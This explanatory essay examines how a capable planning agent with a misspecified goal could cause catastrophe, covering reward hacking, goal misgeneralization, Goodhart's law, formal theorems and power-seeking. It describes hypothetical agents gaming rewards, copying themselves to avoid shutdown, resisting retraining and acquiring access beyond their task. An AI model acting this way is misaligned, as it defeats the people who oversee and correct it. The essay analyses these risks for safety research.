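# How a capable planning agent could cause catastrophe by pursuing a misspecified goal, and how loss of control differs from misuse

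## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

A planning agent predicts the results of possible courses of action, chooses among them by how well they serve a goal, and carries out its choice over many steps. Researchers have argued since 1960 that such an AI system could do enormous harm by effectively pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about, without malfunctioning and without anyone intending the harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a thought experiment in which people ask a future machine, far more capable than they are, to cure cancer as fast as it can. The machine reads the medical literature in hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. A few weeks later it has given everyone alive tumours, because testing the compounds on the whole human population is the quickest way to find a cure.

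In this thought experiment, the harm comes from the system carrying out its plan successfully, with no malfunction. A weaker system given the same instruction would have read some papers, proposed a few compounds and left the trials to a hospital, and its users would never have learned that their instruction was defective. They asked for a fast cure without mentioning consent or the health of people who did not yet have cancer, because no human researcher would have needed telling. The thought experiment also relies on many assumptions that need separate support, above all that the machine could reach every human body and that nobody would stop it during those weeks.

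### What a planning agent does

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) gives the example of a software agent that maintains an electricity company's code. The agent has a model of its surroundings, meaning anything that lets it predict the results of an action, such as whether an edit will speed up the billing program or make a test fail. It draws up candidate plans, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and picks the one whose predicted results score best against its goal, say few power cuts and every test passed. Then it carries out the first steps, compares the results with the prediction, and plans again from the new situation. Replanning matters because a fixed script stops at an obstacle such as a locked door, while a system that replans can look for another way in.

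Route finders and chess programs fit this description closely, but a language model working with tools fits it only loosely. A surrounding program gives the model a task, and the model writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats, for many hours if the task is long. Such a system often writes out a plan, predicts what a command will do, and tries something else when the command fails. But it usually has no separate parts for the model of the world and the score, and it doesn't usually list many complete plans and choose the best. Prediction, goals and habits are all in the same network, and the user's instruction is one of several influences on the next step.

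During training, developers reward the model for passing tests or for giving answers that people rate highly. Marklund and colleagues therefore treat a coding agent as if it picked whatever behaviour maximises that reward. This is an idealisation, because training pushes a model towards behaviour that earns more reward but may not reach the maximum. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that many versions of the argument assume agents have goals and optimise for them, which he says may not be obvious.

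One way to avoid the dispute about what goes on inside a system is to look at its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compare two explanations of what a system does, one that it is pursuing some reward and the other that it is a mechanism that isn't pursuing any. They count the system as goal-directed if the first explanation makes its actual behaviour more probable. A language-model agent could meet that standard on some tasks and not on others, and the argument would apply to it to the extent that it did. Langosco and colleagues calculated the two probabilities in a small grid world, but doing the same for a large language model would be far harder.

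### True and proxy objectives

The true objective is what the designers or users want, including everything they did not think to say. The proxy objective is the measurable goal, reward or instruction that they in fact give the agent or train it on. In a simplified version of the notation that Marklund and colleagues use, with π for a plan, o for an outcome and Pr(o | π) for the probability that the plan leads to the outcome, two sums over all possible outcomes describe the situation:

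- the agent picks the plan that maximises Σ Pr(o | π) × proxy(o)
- people receive Σ Pr(o | π) × true(o)

Better knowledge of the world improves the estimate of Pr(o | π), and the agent uses that knowledge only to raise the first sum. Both scores depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that produced them, which makes the objectives "consequentialist". Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

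A goal is misspecified when the proxy objective ranks some outcomes differently from the true one. Almost any goal is misspecified by this definition, so misspecification alone is not cause for alarm. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The way a proxy diverges from the true objective can affect how bad the gap gets, and it can diverge in three main ways.

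Designers can write the reward badly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a player's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they take a special form in which going round in a loop earns nothing. A reward learned from data can also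 be wrong. Developers commonly fit a neural network to people's choices between pairs of outcomes and derive the reward from its predictions. Where those predictions are wrong, the agent is given an incorrect reward to optimise.

Instructions go wrong when they leave something out, as in the cancer case. Russell also imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes this literally and reaches 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit to the instruction, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerving through traffic to stay at the limit. Russell grants that enough amendments would eventually produce something like a skilled driver in a bit of a hurry. This works for driving because its effects are local and millions of test miles expose the gaps one by one, but a system that can affect the whole world can't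 be tested this way.

The remaining route is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and collecting them delayed its reward. (Later retellings, including Thorstad's, say the agent ignored the chests, but in the experiment it only opened them later.) *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reuses the maze, explains why training could not expose the error. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like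 one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests the two usually behave differently. The agent acts on the goal it has learned, so the effect on its plans is the same as if the reward had been wrong.

Thorstad accepts that errors of these kinds may arise in advanced systems and escape detection, but he doubts that they will grow large enough to lead to humanity's disempowerment. He told GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is fair evidence against the omission route for systems that take instructions in ordinary language, since they can fill in much of what the user left unsaid. It is weaker evidence against the other two routes. The boat agent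 did not misread an instruction, and a model's answer in conversation shows what it can recognise as wrong, not what training on outcomes has led it to do during a long task.

On misgeneralization, Thorstad argues that wider training narrows the range of possible errors, and the experiments support him in part. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent then ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for agents that trained only in short episodes, with monsters always present. They kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and longer training episodes fixed this. But the coin game already generated its levels at random to encourage robust learning,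 and that variety had not been enough. The researchers had to vary the coin's position, and they knew to do so because they had designed the training levels to cause the confusion. Thorstad is right, though, that an agent hoarding keys is far from the kind of error that would threaten humanity, and it takes further steps to get from such cases to a catastrophe.

### The argument in five steps

1. The goal is wrong. The proxy objective, or the goal the agent has learned from it, ranks some outcomes above others that people would much prefer.
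2. Strong planning finds extreme ways to satisfy the goal. The better an agent predicts and searches, the more likely it is to find plans that score very well and sacrifice whatever the goal omits.
3. Those plans use common subgoals. Money, computing power, access to other systems and continued operation help with a great many goals, so agents with quite different goals would pursue them.
4. People cannot correct the agent in time. They fail to notice the problem, or they notice and cannot stop the agent or change its goal before the damage is done.
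5. The harm is catastrophic. It undoes a large part of what people value in the world as it would be without the agent, and does not merely fall short of the best possible result.

The boat race illustrates only the first two steps, on a small scale. The agent had nothing to gain outside the game, and OpenAI could end the run at any time. Marklund and colleagues, who offer a mathematical proof of catastrophe under certain conditions, accept that most recorded cases of reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective) are benign and that designers can typically repair the objective. So the examples most often cited for the argument support its least contested part. Thorstad mainly attacks step 3, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. He works from a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which also includes the premises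 that powerful agents will become feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The five steps omit those premises because they concern what would happen once such an agent is at work.

None of the steps requires malice or consciousness. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that it takes only a highly competent machine and humans who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. That overstates the case, since competence and a flawed goal give only the first two steps and make the third more likely. His claim about consciousness is stronger. In an interview with CNN (2023), he said that whether AI systems are conscious is irrelevant to whether they endanger humanity. A program that predicts and chooses well will carry out its plan whether or not it experiences anything.

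In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and a system could have that skill in full while its goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis answers the common objection that a really intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish. It is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show how likely developers are to build a capable system with a harmful goal.

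### Where the argument came from

Most of the ideas in this argument are older than the AI systems they are now applied to. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. At the time, draughts programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. His examples were the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water, and a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock. Wiener covered wrong goals and corrections that come too late, but said little about subgoals. Stephen Omohundro addressed these in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that advanced systems with harmless goals would still tend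 to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps against it. In a talk on the website Self-Aware Systems (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists shutdown. Bostrom restated the point as the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with orthogonality. In his book, Russell brought the argument to a general audience as the "King Midas problem", after the king who got exactly what he asked for, and traced it to the usual practice in AI research of giving machines fixed objectives.

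### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably steer or stop it. Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally. Published definitions differ, but Russell's cancer machine is a clear case of loss of control. If someone had ordered the same machine to give tumours to an enemy, that would have been misuse. *Rogue AIs*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, lists malicious actors and uncontrolled systems as separate hazards. It also describes how a malicious person could cause both by giving an agent ambitious goals and too little supervision.

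## Why stronger planning makes a wrong goal more dangerous

A stronger planner better achieves both the right and the wrong parts of a flawed goal, so it isn't obvious that it will do more harm than a weaker one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a simple mathematical model to find out when it will.

### Goals that leave something out

In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers include only some of these attributes in the agent's goal, and the agent changes the world step by step to score better on it. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement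 into the goal, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes went into the goal.

A smaller example shows why value rises before it falls. An agent divides 100 units of effort between two things, x and y. The true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on the same thing adds less than the one before. The agent's goal, however, is only to increase x. It starts with 20 units on x and 80 on y, where the true value is 13.4. As it moves effort towards x, the true value rises to a maximum of 14.1 at 50/50. The agent keeps going because its own score is still rising, and the true value falls to 13.4 at 80/20 and 10 at 100/0. An agent too weak to get past 50/50 would only have raised the true value, so its designers would have had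 good reason to think they had chosen the right goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's changes to the world eventually settle, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible level. If some effort were still going into a missing attribute, the agent could score higher by moving a little of that effort to an attribute in the goal, so its changes would not yet have settled.

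This need not be a disaster. In the example, losing y altogether removes about a quarter of the value people started with. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Mathematically, for any given amount of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set.) Second, at least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough. Both conditions hold if the true value is log x + log y instead. With base-10 logarithms, the value is 3.2 at 20/80 and 3.4 at 50/50. When y falls to a thousandth of a unit, the value is −1, and every further tenfold cut reduces it by another 1, without limit. Food and air plausibly work like this, since nothing else makes up for having none. Under these conditions, the outcome doesn't depend on how the agent searches or which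 attributes the designers left out.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the main theorem explains less than it seems to. It shows how bad things would get if a missing attribute could fall far enough, but not whether it can. In the square-root example, an agent that began with 16 units on x, 16 on y and the rest unused would raise the true value from 8 to 10, leaving people better off. Neth gives a similar case, in which the lower limit on an attribute prevents the harm. He also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true value that can only get so bad, although maximising a proxy can plainly do harm there too. The theorem also covers only where optimisation ends up and gives no estimate of how long it takes to get there.

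These criticisms of the theorem are fair, but optimizing a proxy still helps only until the gains are worth less than what is lost in the attributes the proxy omits. Whether the losses become catastrophic depends on how far those attributes can fall and how much people care about them, neither of which is given by the mathematics.

Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. Its research improves at first, but later its members flood the journals with variations on the same paper. The law covers several mechanisms, some of them fairly harmless. In the mildest, the measure equals the true quantity plus random error, so the option with the highest score tends to have a large error as well. If the quantity and the error vary equally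 and follow normal distributions, an option that scores 10 above average has an expected true value only 5 above average. Harder selection still helps in this case, because the true quantity keeps rising with the score. The effort example is harmful for a different reason, because raising the measure uses up something else people want.

Data from ordinary conditions may not reveal which mechanism is at work, since the measure and the true quantity can rise together under either one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that a positive correlation between proxy and target does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other. It also warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

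### Goals that name everything

A goal can be unsafe even if it includes everything people care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied goals that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They describe an agent that runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget and, like the owners, cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The agent always ends at a point where it could improve one only by giving up some of the other. There are many such points, and at one of them the kitchen makes as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. For some weighting of the two attributes, the agent prefers that result to all others.

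Their railway example brings out the part that capability plays. Two trains are coming to a junction, and an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible results. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth is a crash, which they value at 0. The agent's values agree with theirs except that it values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues represent the agent's power by a number k. In one version of their model, if all four results are equally likely to begin with, the agent brings about each of them with a probability proportional to e^(k × the agent's value for it). At k = 0 it picks at random, and as k grows it concentrates on whatever it values most. Applying the formula to the junction gives these figures:

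| Power (k) | Agent's average score | Average true value | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

The agent has the same goal in every row. At low power, the error in that goal hardly matters because the agent isn't good enough at achieving it.

In a version of the model with a continuous range of states, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic goal always exists, however strict a test of agreement the designers impose. Even if the agent's values match people's almost everywhere, the remaining disagreement can be a very narrow spike at the worst state of all, and a powerful enough agent will head for that state. The researchers note that their proof doesn't estimate how often training would produce such a goal, and that the spike they use is not a particularly natural function.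 There is evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which might make such spikes rare, but nobody has used this to estimate how rare.

### What happened when agents became more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for the same pattern in agents that learn by trial and error. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different capability on each flawed reward and measured the results by the true reward. They varied capability mostly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task.

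In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in four of those five the change was abrupt. In one traffic case, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the flawed reward was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks kept the cars they controlled stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to brake. The average journey became much longer because some passengers never reached their destinations.

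Results from the smaller networks gave little warning of this switch. Pan and colleagues also tested several automatic detectors, which compared an agent's behaviour with that of a smaller agent known to be acceptable. Each did poorly on at least one task.

Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one. In the epidemic task, more virus testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, where the flawed reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as in the effort example. The flawed rewards were not obviously bad, since in most cases they had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even among the trained agents.

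Two of the five failures can be read more favorably, however. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward also counted the political damage from acting before people could see the need. In the diabetes task, the larger network did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. It scored worse because it used more insulin and the researchers had defined the true reward as cost, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network's treatment. The clearest evidence is therefore the traffic task, where three of the four flawed rewards led to worse results.

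The remaining four flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded the Riverraid agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary way, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. So greater capability made only some of the tolerable proxies harmful. These were also small networks, each trained on a single task, and they reacted to their surroundings without comparing long plans. The results don't show how often the same thing happens in present-day systems.

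Later work studied the problem in language models, which developers often train on rewards learned from people's choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Cross and colleagues' survey of earlier research, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how the losses from over-optimising such a reward grow in GPT-3 models, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found conditions under which RLHF is likely to end in what they call catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues focused on heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors in the reward are rare but not vanishingly so. In that case, the common safeguard of penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour does not solve the problem.

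*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward for an answer as a weighted sum, α × (how acceptable the answer is) + (1 − α) × (a spurious feature that raters happened to favour, such as a confident tone). Optimisation pushes the model towards answers with a higher total, but the increase may come from the spurious feature rather than from acceptability. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well beforehand.

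Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that almost any two different reward functions are "hackable", meaning that some change in behaviour scores better on one and worse on the other. This supports the view that nearly every practical goal leaves room for error. But the definition does not distinguish hackable rewards that could do people great harm from those that could do almost none.

### How bad an outcome has to be

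Mathematical work on wrong goals usually measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. An agent can fall a long way short and still leave everyone better off than before, so this is a poor measure of danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a paper from November, propose two other points of comparison, and set them against a third that some researchers already use:

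- Baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent and life goes on without it.
- Orthogonal value is what they can expect from a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences.
- Worst-case value is what an equally able agent would bring about if it knew what people wanted and set out to do the opposite.

An agent does harm if its results fall below the baseline. Minor accidents, such as a robot knocking over a vase, also meet that definition, so the definition adds a scale for severity. Performance is "η-catastrophic" if it is no better than η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value), where η is a number between 0 and 1 and orthogonal value is the average value of a course unrelated to people's wishes. This means the agent has covered at least a share η of the distance from baseline down to orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues calculate these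 values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one spot that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. People have already moved the world some way towards the good spot and would go on doing so. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from their progress so far and 3.7 from the progress still to come. Orthogonal value is 0, because an unrelated course is as likely to pass near the bad spot as near the good one. An agent whose results averaged 3.9 would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic, having undone half of the value people had or could expect.

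The difference between orthogonal and worst-case value is easier to picture in another example, the building game Minecraft. A player who has spent a long time building a city brings in an AI agent to help. The player has a phobia of spiders and would hate a city of spider-shaped buildings more than no city at all. The definition of orthogonal value makes "unrelated to human preferences" precise by using the probability distribution with the shortest description in a programming language. A world of randomly chosen blocks comes close to this, because its distribution takes only 12 symbols of Python to write, not counting the parts that every such program shares. Such a world would almost certainly contain no city and no spiders.

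An agent indifferent to the player would take the city apart if it needed the blocks, but it would have no reason to build spiders or knock down buildings that were not in its way. Its results should therefore fall between baseline and orthogonal value, and closer to orthogonal value the more of the world it uses. Only an agent trying to hurt the player would score far below orthogonal value, so a score that low helps to distinguish malice from indifference. Marklund and colleagues compare the indifferent agent to people who cut down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals living there but much less terrible than if people had set out to torture them.

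This informal argument works best for goals that have nothing to do with people. A goal that is partly about people could do worse than an unrelated one. Russell's cancer machine, for example, needs living patients with tumours, and it is not clear that such a world is better than one in which people play no part. In the railway example, the agent's values agree with people's on three results out of four, but a powerful agent still ends up at the worst result.

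Another weakness is that the definition averages over every possible outcome of building and deploying an agent. A design with a 10 percent chance of bringing the world down to orthogonal value, and otherwise no effect, is 0.1-catastrophic, which seems reasonable. But suppose that baseline value is 100, orthogonal value is 0, and the design raises the world to 120 in the other 90 percent of cases. The average is then 108, so the definition counts the design as beneficial, even though many people would want to know about the 10 percent chance separately.

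### How much information a safe goal needs

In March 2026, the same three researchers had published a theorem on how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent for its goal to be safe. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The theorem can be written as

I(true; proxy) ≥ (1/p) × KL(T ‖ F)

with the following meanings:

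- I(true; proxy) is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy reward, that is, the number of bits that the proxy carries about what people want.
- p is attainability. For any one outcome, it is the chance that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.
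- T is the safety threshold, the lowest average true reward that the designers would accept, on a scale with a maximum of 1.
- F is the floor. It is the average true reward that a capable agent would produce by optimising an unrelated goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. Here it equals T × log₂(T/F) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − F)). It is zero if T and F are equal and grows as F gets smaller.

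Intuitively, the designer has to supply a contingency list. This is like sending a friend to a strange city where most hotels are awful, with a list of hotels you know are decent. If each hotel has a one in a thousand chance of having a free room, the list needs about a thousand names before your friend can expect to find a bed. The KL term is roughly the information needed to choose each name well, and 1/p is the length of the list. If the list is too short, your friend ends up in a hotel chosen for reasons unrelated to comfort.

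With a threshold of 0.5 and a floor of 0.001, the KL term is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5005), or about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 4 million bits, about half a megabyte, or the length of a novel. If attainability is one in a trillion, the goal must contain at least half a terabyte or so. Nearly all of the size comes from attainability, since lowering the floor from one in a thousand to one in a trillion raises the KL term only from 4 bits to 19.

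An outcome here means an entire history of what the agent observes. For the agent that maintains an electricity company's code, this would include every request, every piece of data and every log. Any one such history is very unlikely to be attainable, so the researchers expect p to be tiny. They describe how such an agent might reduce power cuts by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns. Its designers could forbid that once they had thought of it, but the theorem is meant to show that there are too many such possibilities to forbid one at a time.

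The proof assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the true reward of every other. An agent that learned a blackout in March is bad would therefore learn nothing about a blackout in April. The researchers acknowledge that human values don't work this way, so they add a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known classes. All outcomes in a class have the same reward, and the rewards of different classes are independent. Attainability is now the chance of achieving any outcome in the class. If "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" were a single class and a capable agent could achieve it half the time, the requirement would drop from 4 million bits to 8.

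The researchers argue that classes of outcomes are unlikely to help much, but their argument relies on a special case in which either every outcome in a class is attainable or none is. That seems wrong for broad classes. If you tell a friend that any three-star hotel will do, it hardly matters that most are full, because some will still have rooms. But broad classes bring back the problem from the restaurant and railway examples. A strong planner will look for the outcomes in the class that best suit its goal, and these may be ones the designers would have excluded had they thought of them.

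Setting the floor at 0.001 also involves a large assumption, that an agent with an unrelated goal would destroy nearly everything people care about. This is plausible for an agent that can reshape the world and has reasons to do so. If an agent with an unrelated goal would mostly leave people alone, the floor is much higher and the requirement shrinks. With a floor of 0.4, the KL term is about 0.03 bits, and once the floor reaches the threshold, the theorem requires nothing. The theorem therefore assumes an agent with the power to do catastrophic damage and cannot be used to show that a system will have such power. The floor is also different from orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues used a reference value based on unrelated goals in an early version of the March paper, but in November they called it problematic because it depends on what an agent with such a goal would be likely to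 achieve.

The March paper also gives much larger numbers than the ones above. It suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency list might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. Picking a decent hotel out of a thousand takes about ten bits, however many pages it would take to describe the building. For the KL term to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the floor would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That might be true if outcomes were random strings of data, nearly all of them worthless, but it is much harder to believe if the agent can group similar outcomes together.

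The theorem covers an agent that receives its goal once, before it learns about its environment, and then finds the plan that scores best. Developers can correct a goal while the system is running, and the researchers recommend this to reduce the burden of specifying it in advance. They also show that limiting how hard the agent optimises can avoid the catastrophe. Developers usually stop training present-day models well before any maximum and then leave them unchanged in use. The researchers say that when such systems are safe is an open question, but in their abstract they extend the results to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces.

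### What language models already know about human values

The most natural reply to the theorem is that language models already contain the necessary information. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, fear, forbid and regret. The largest openly published models take up hundreds of gigabytes. Only part of that concerns human values, but a requirement of a few million bits looks modest by comparison, and even half a terabyte would not be absurd. A designer could give a short instruction that draws on everything the model has learned, instead of writing the contingency list by hand. The experiment in which GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to cure cancer is a small example.

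Marklund and colleagues' November paper gives some support to this reply. They point out that the present state of the world carries information about human preferences, because people have spent a long time arranging it to suit themselves. Evolution has also matched people to their surroundings, so they want oxygen and live where it is available. The March theorem, by contrast, assumes that what a capable agent could attain reveals nothing about what people would like.

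However, the theorem covers only information in the goal that the agent acts on. A model can know a great deal about human values without being guided by that knowledge. For example, a coding agent may be able to explain why loosening the safety limits is dangerous and still loosen them because training rewarded fewer power cuts.

Even when the goal contains the information, it has to be accurate for the situations the planner considers. A learned picture of human values is likely to be most reliable for situations that people often write about. A strong planner searches far beyond these and favours options that its goal rates too highly. The GPT-3 results suggest that rewards learned from people do break down under enough optimisation, though in much older models than those now in use. But a picture of human values learned from so much text may generalise far better than a reward fitted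 to a limited set of comparisons, and catastrophic errors in it could be as rare as Cross and colleagues suspect. The disagreement is therefore about whether errors in learned values shrink faster as models improve than stronger planning finds the errors that remain.

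## Why plans for different goals call for the same resources and access

An agent with a badly wrong goal can still do little damage if its plans stay within a small task. The third step of the argument is that its plans will extend further, because computing power, money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Most critics accept some version of the claim and mainly dispute the inference.

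### How a planner arrives at the same four subgoals

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect advanced agents to try to keep running, keep their goals, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. An agent can do these things without an instinct for them. Suppose the agent that maintains an electricity company's code aims to have as few power cuts as possible over the next year.

If the company intends to switch the agent off on Friday, the agent may predict that a faulty update will go through next week and cut power to a district, and that it would catch the update if it were still running. Plans that keep the agent running therefore score better, including a plan to start a copy of itself on another server. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If the agent instead expects a better system to replace it, the same calculation favours shutdown.

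Suppose the company wants to retrain the agent to cut costs. The agent may predict that its retrained self would drop some expensive safety checks and cause more power cuts. It judges that outcome by its current goal, the only one it has, so it prefers plans that avoid the retraining. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means does not require it. Even if they are right, a planner that scores every future by its current goal will tend to protect that goal.

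Resources give the agent more options. With more computing power, it could simulate the grid before each update, and with access to the control room, it could reroute electricity itself. Having more options can't make its best available plan worse. Better capabilities also make the agent's predictions more accurate, so if it spent a month building a better model of the grid, it could make up for the lost time over the other eleven.

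Pursuing any of these subgoals takes time and effort, which usually isn't worthwhile on a small task. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would only delay the milk. Such preparation is worthwhile mainly for long, difficult and open-ended goals.

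An agent can also come to value resources for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want as an end with what they want only as a means. An agent trained on such a reward may pursue the means even where they are useless, as the agent in the maze did when it kept collecting keys it had no chests for. Instrumental convergence is a different problem that doesn't require this confusion, because the agent seeks resources only as far as they serve its goal.

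### Power as the average ability to achieve goals

Survival, resources and better capabilities all increase what an agent can do, so researchers often group them together as power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form and proved that, in many environments, most goals favour it. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. It consists of:

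- a finite set of states that the world can be in
- a finite set of actions
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action taken
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for every step it has to wait

A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. For any goal and any starting state s, there is a highest total of discounted rewards that an agent could expect if it acted perfectly. Call this total V(s). Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

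POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over many goals, of (V(s) − R(s))

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step. Power in this sense is how well an agent could be expected to do from a given position if you did not know its goal.

A toy case shows how the definition leads to a prediction. An agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and move to a junction, where it must choose one of three end states, A, B or C. These might be three jobs it could do from then on. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches, including "off", and collects that state's reward at every step. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

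Being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number, while being at the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, so it will choose whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is best for three in four goals.

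Staying on is the better choice under more goals when the agent is more patient. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the reward for being off with the reward for being at the junction, and each is higher under half of all goals. The share of goals under which staying on is better is 0.5 + 0.25γ, which gives 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5 and almost 75 percent at γ = 0.99.

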